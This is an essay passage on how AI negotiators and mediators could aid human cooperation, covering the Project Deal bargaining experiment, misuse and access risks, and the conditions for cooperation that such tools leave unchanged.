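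The best evidence on negotiation comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them without asking for approval. The models made 186 real trades worth just over $4,000 in total. One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but participants mostly thought the deals were fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

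Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. Telling a model to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. The participants were colleagues with $100 each to spend, so they had little reason to cheat. Even so, the experiment suggests that AI can help people make more deals while shifting the gains towards whoever has the better model, without the others noticing.

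### Abuse and uneven access

Forethought warns that the tools it discusses could help people cooperate against everyone else. A mediator that keeps secrets would be useful to firms that want to fix prices, criminals and people planning a coup. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that commitment tools could start a race to make threats, or lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them. Forethought still thinks that carefully chosen versions would do more good than harm, because somebody will probably build these tools anyway and society could use them to organise against people who collude. It considers the question open and asks for more analysis.

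Access will probably be uneven too. Businesses have an obvious reason to buy tools that speed up negotiation, but Forethought expects diplomats and governments to adopt them more slowly. The tools could therefore arrive last in the areas where the third premise is already strongest. If most AI mediators ran on the same few models, a single bias could also affect thousands of agreements.

People who rely on technology to help them cooperate may also lose the habit of doing it themselves. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hirokazu Shirado and others had pairs of people remotely drive robot vehicles that could get in each other's way. Automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way. Automatic steering prevented crashes without either driver having to give way, but it also stopped drivers from learning to take turns, and this effect lasted after the researchers switched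 the steering off. Tools that help people see when to cooperate may therefore do more lasting good than tools that remove the need to cooperate.

Human attention is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but people would have to check that the AI represented their views faithfully, and they might feel less bound by an agreement they had no part in making.

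### What better tools leave alone

If they work, these tools would directly improve several conditions for cooperation. Monitoring raises the chance of catching a cheat. Arbitration makes it more likely that a cheat will be punished, and group mediation helps people learn what others will accept.

AI matchmaking could make cooperation easier in some ways and harder in others. Forethought imagines AI helpers that constantly search for promising partners, which would lead to many deals that never happen today. But if Rose can quickly replace Bill, she loses less if he stops working with her, so he would have to catch more of her cheating to deter her, unless her new partners could see how she had treated him.

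Other conditions would hardly change. A stranger who wants to burn down the post office has no interest in mediation. A declining state could learn at once that its rival had broken a promise, but by then the rival might be too strong to punish.

Mediation can't restore lost leverage either. Once Rose can dye her own caps, even an impartial mediator will give Bill a smaller share than before, and if her dye becomes good enough, there will be no deal to mediate.
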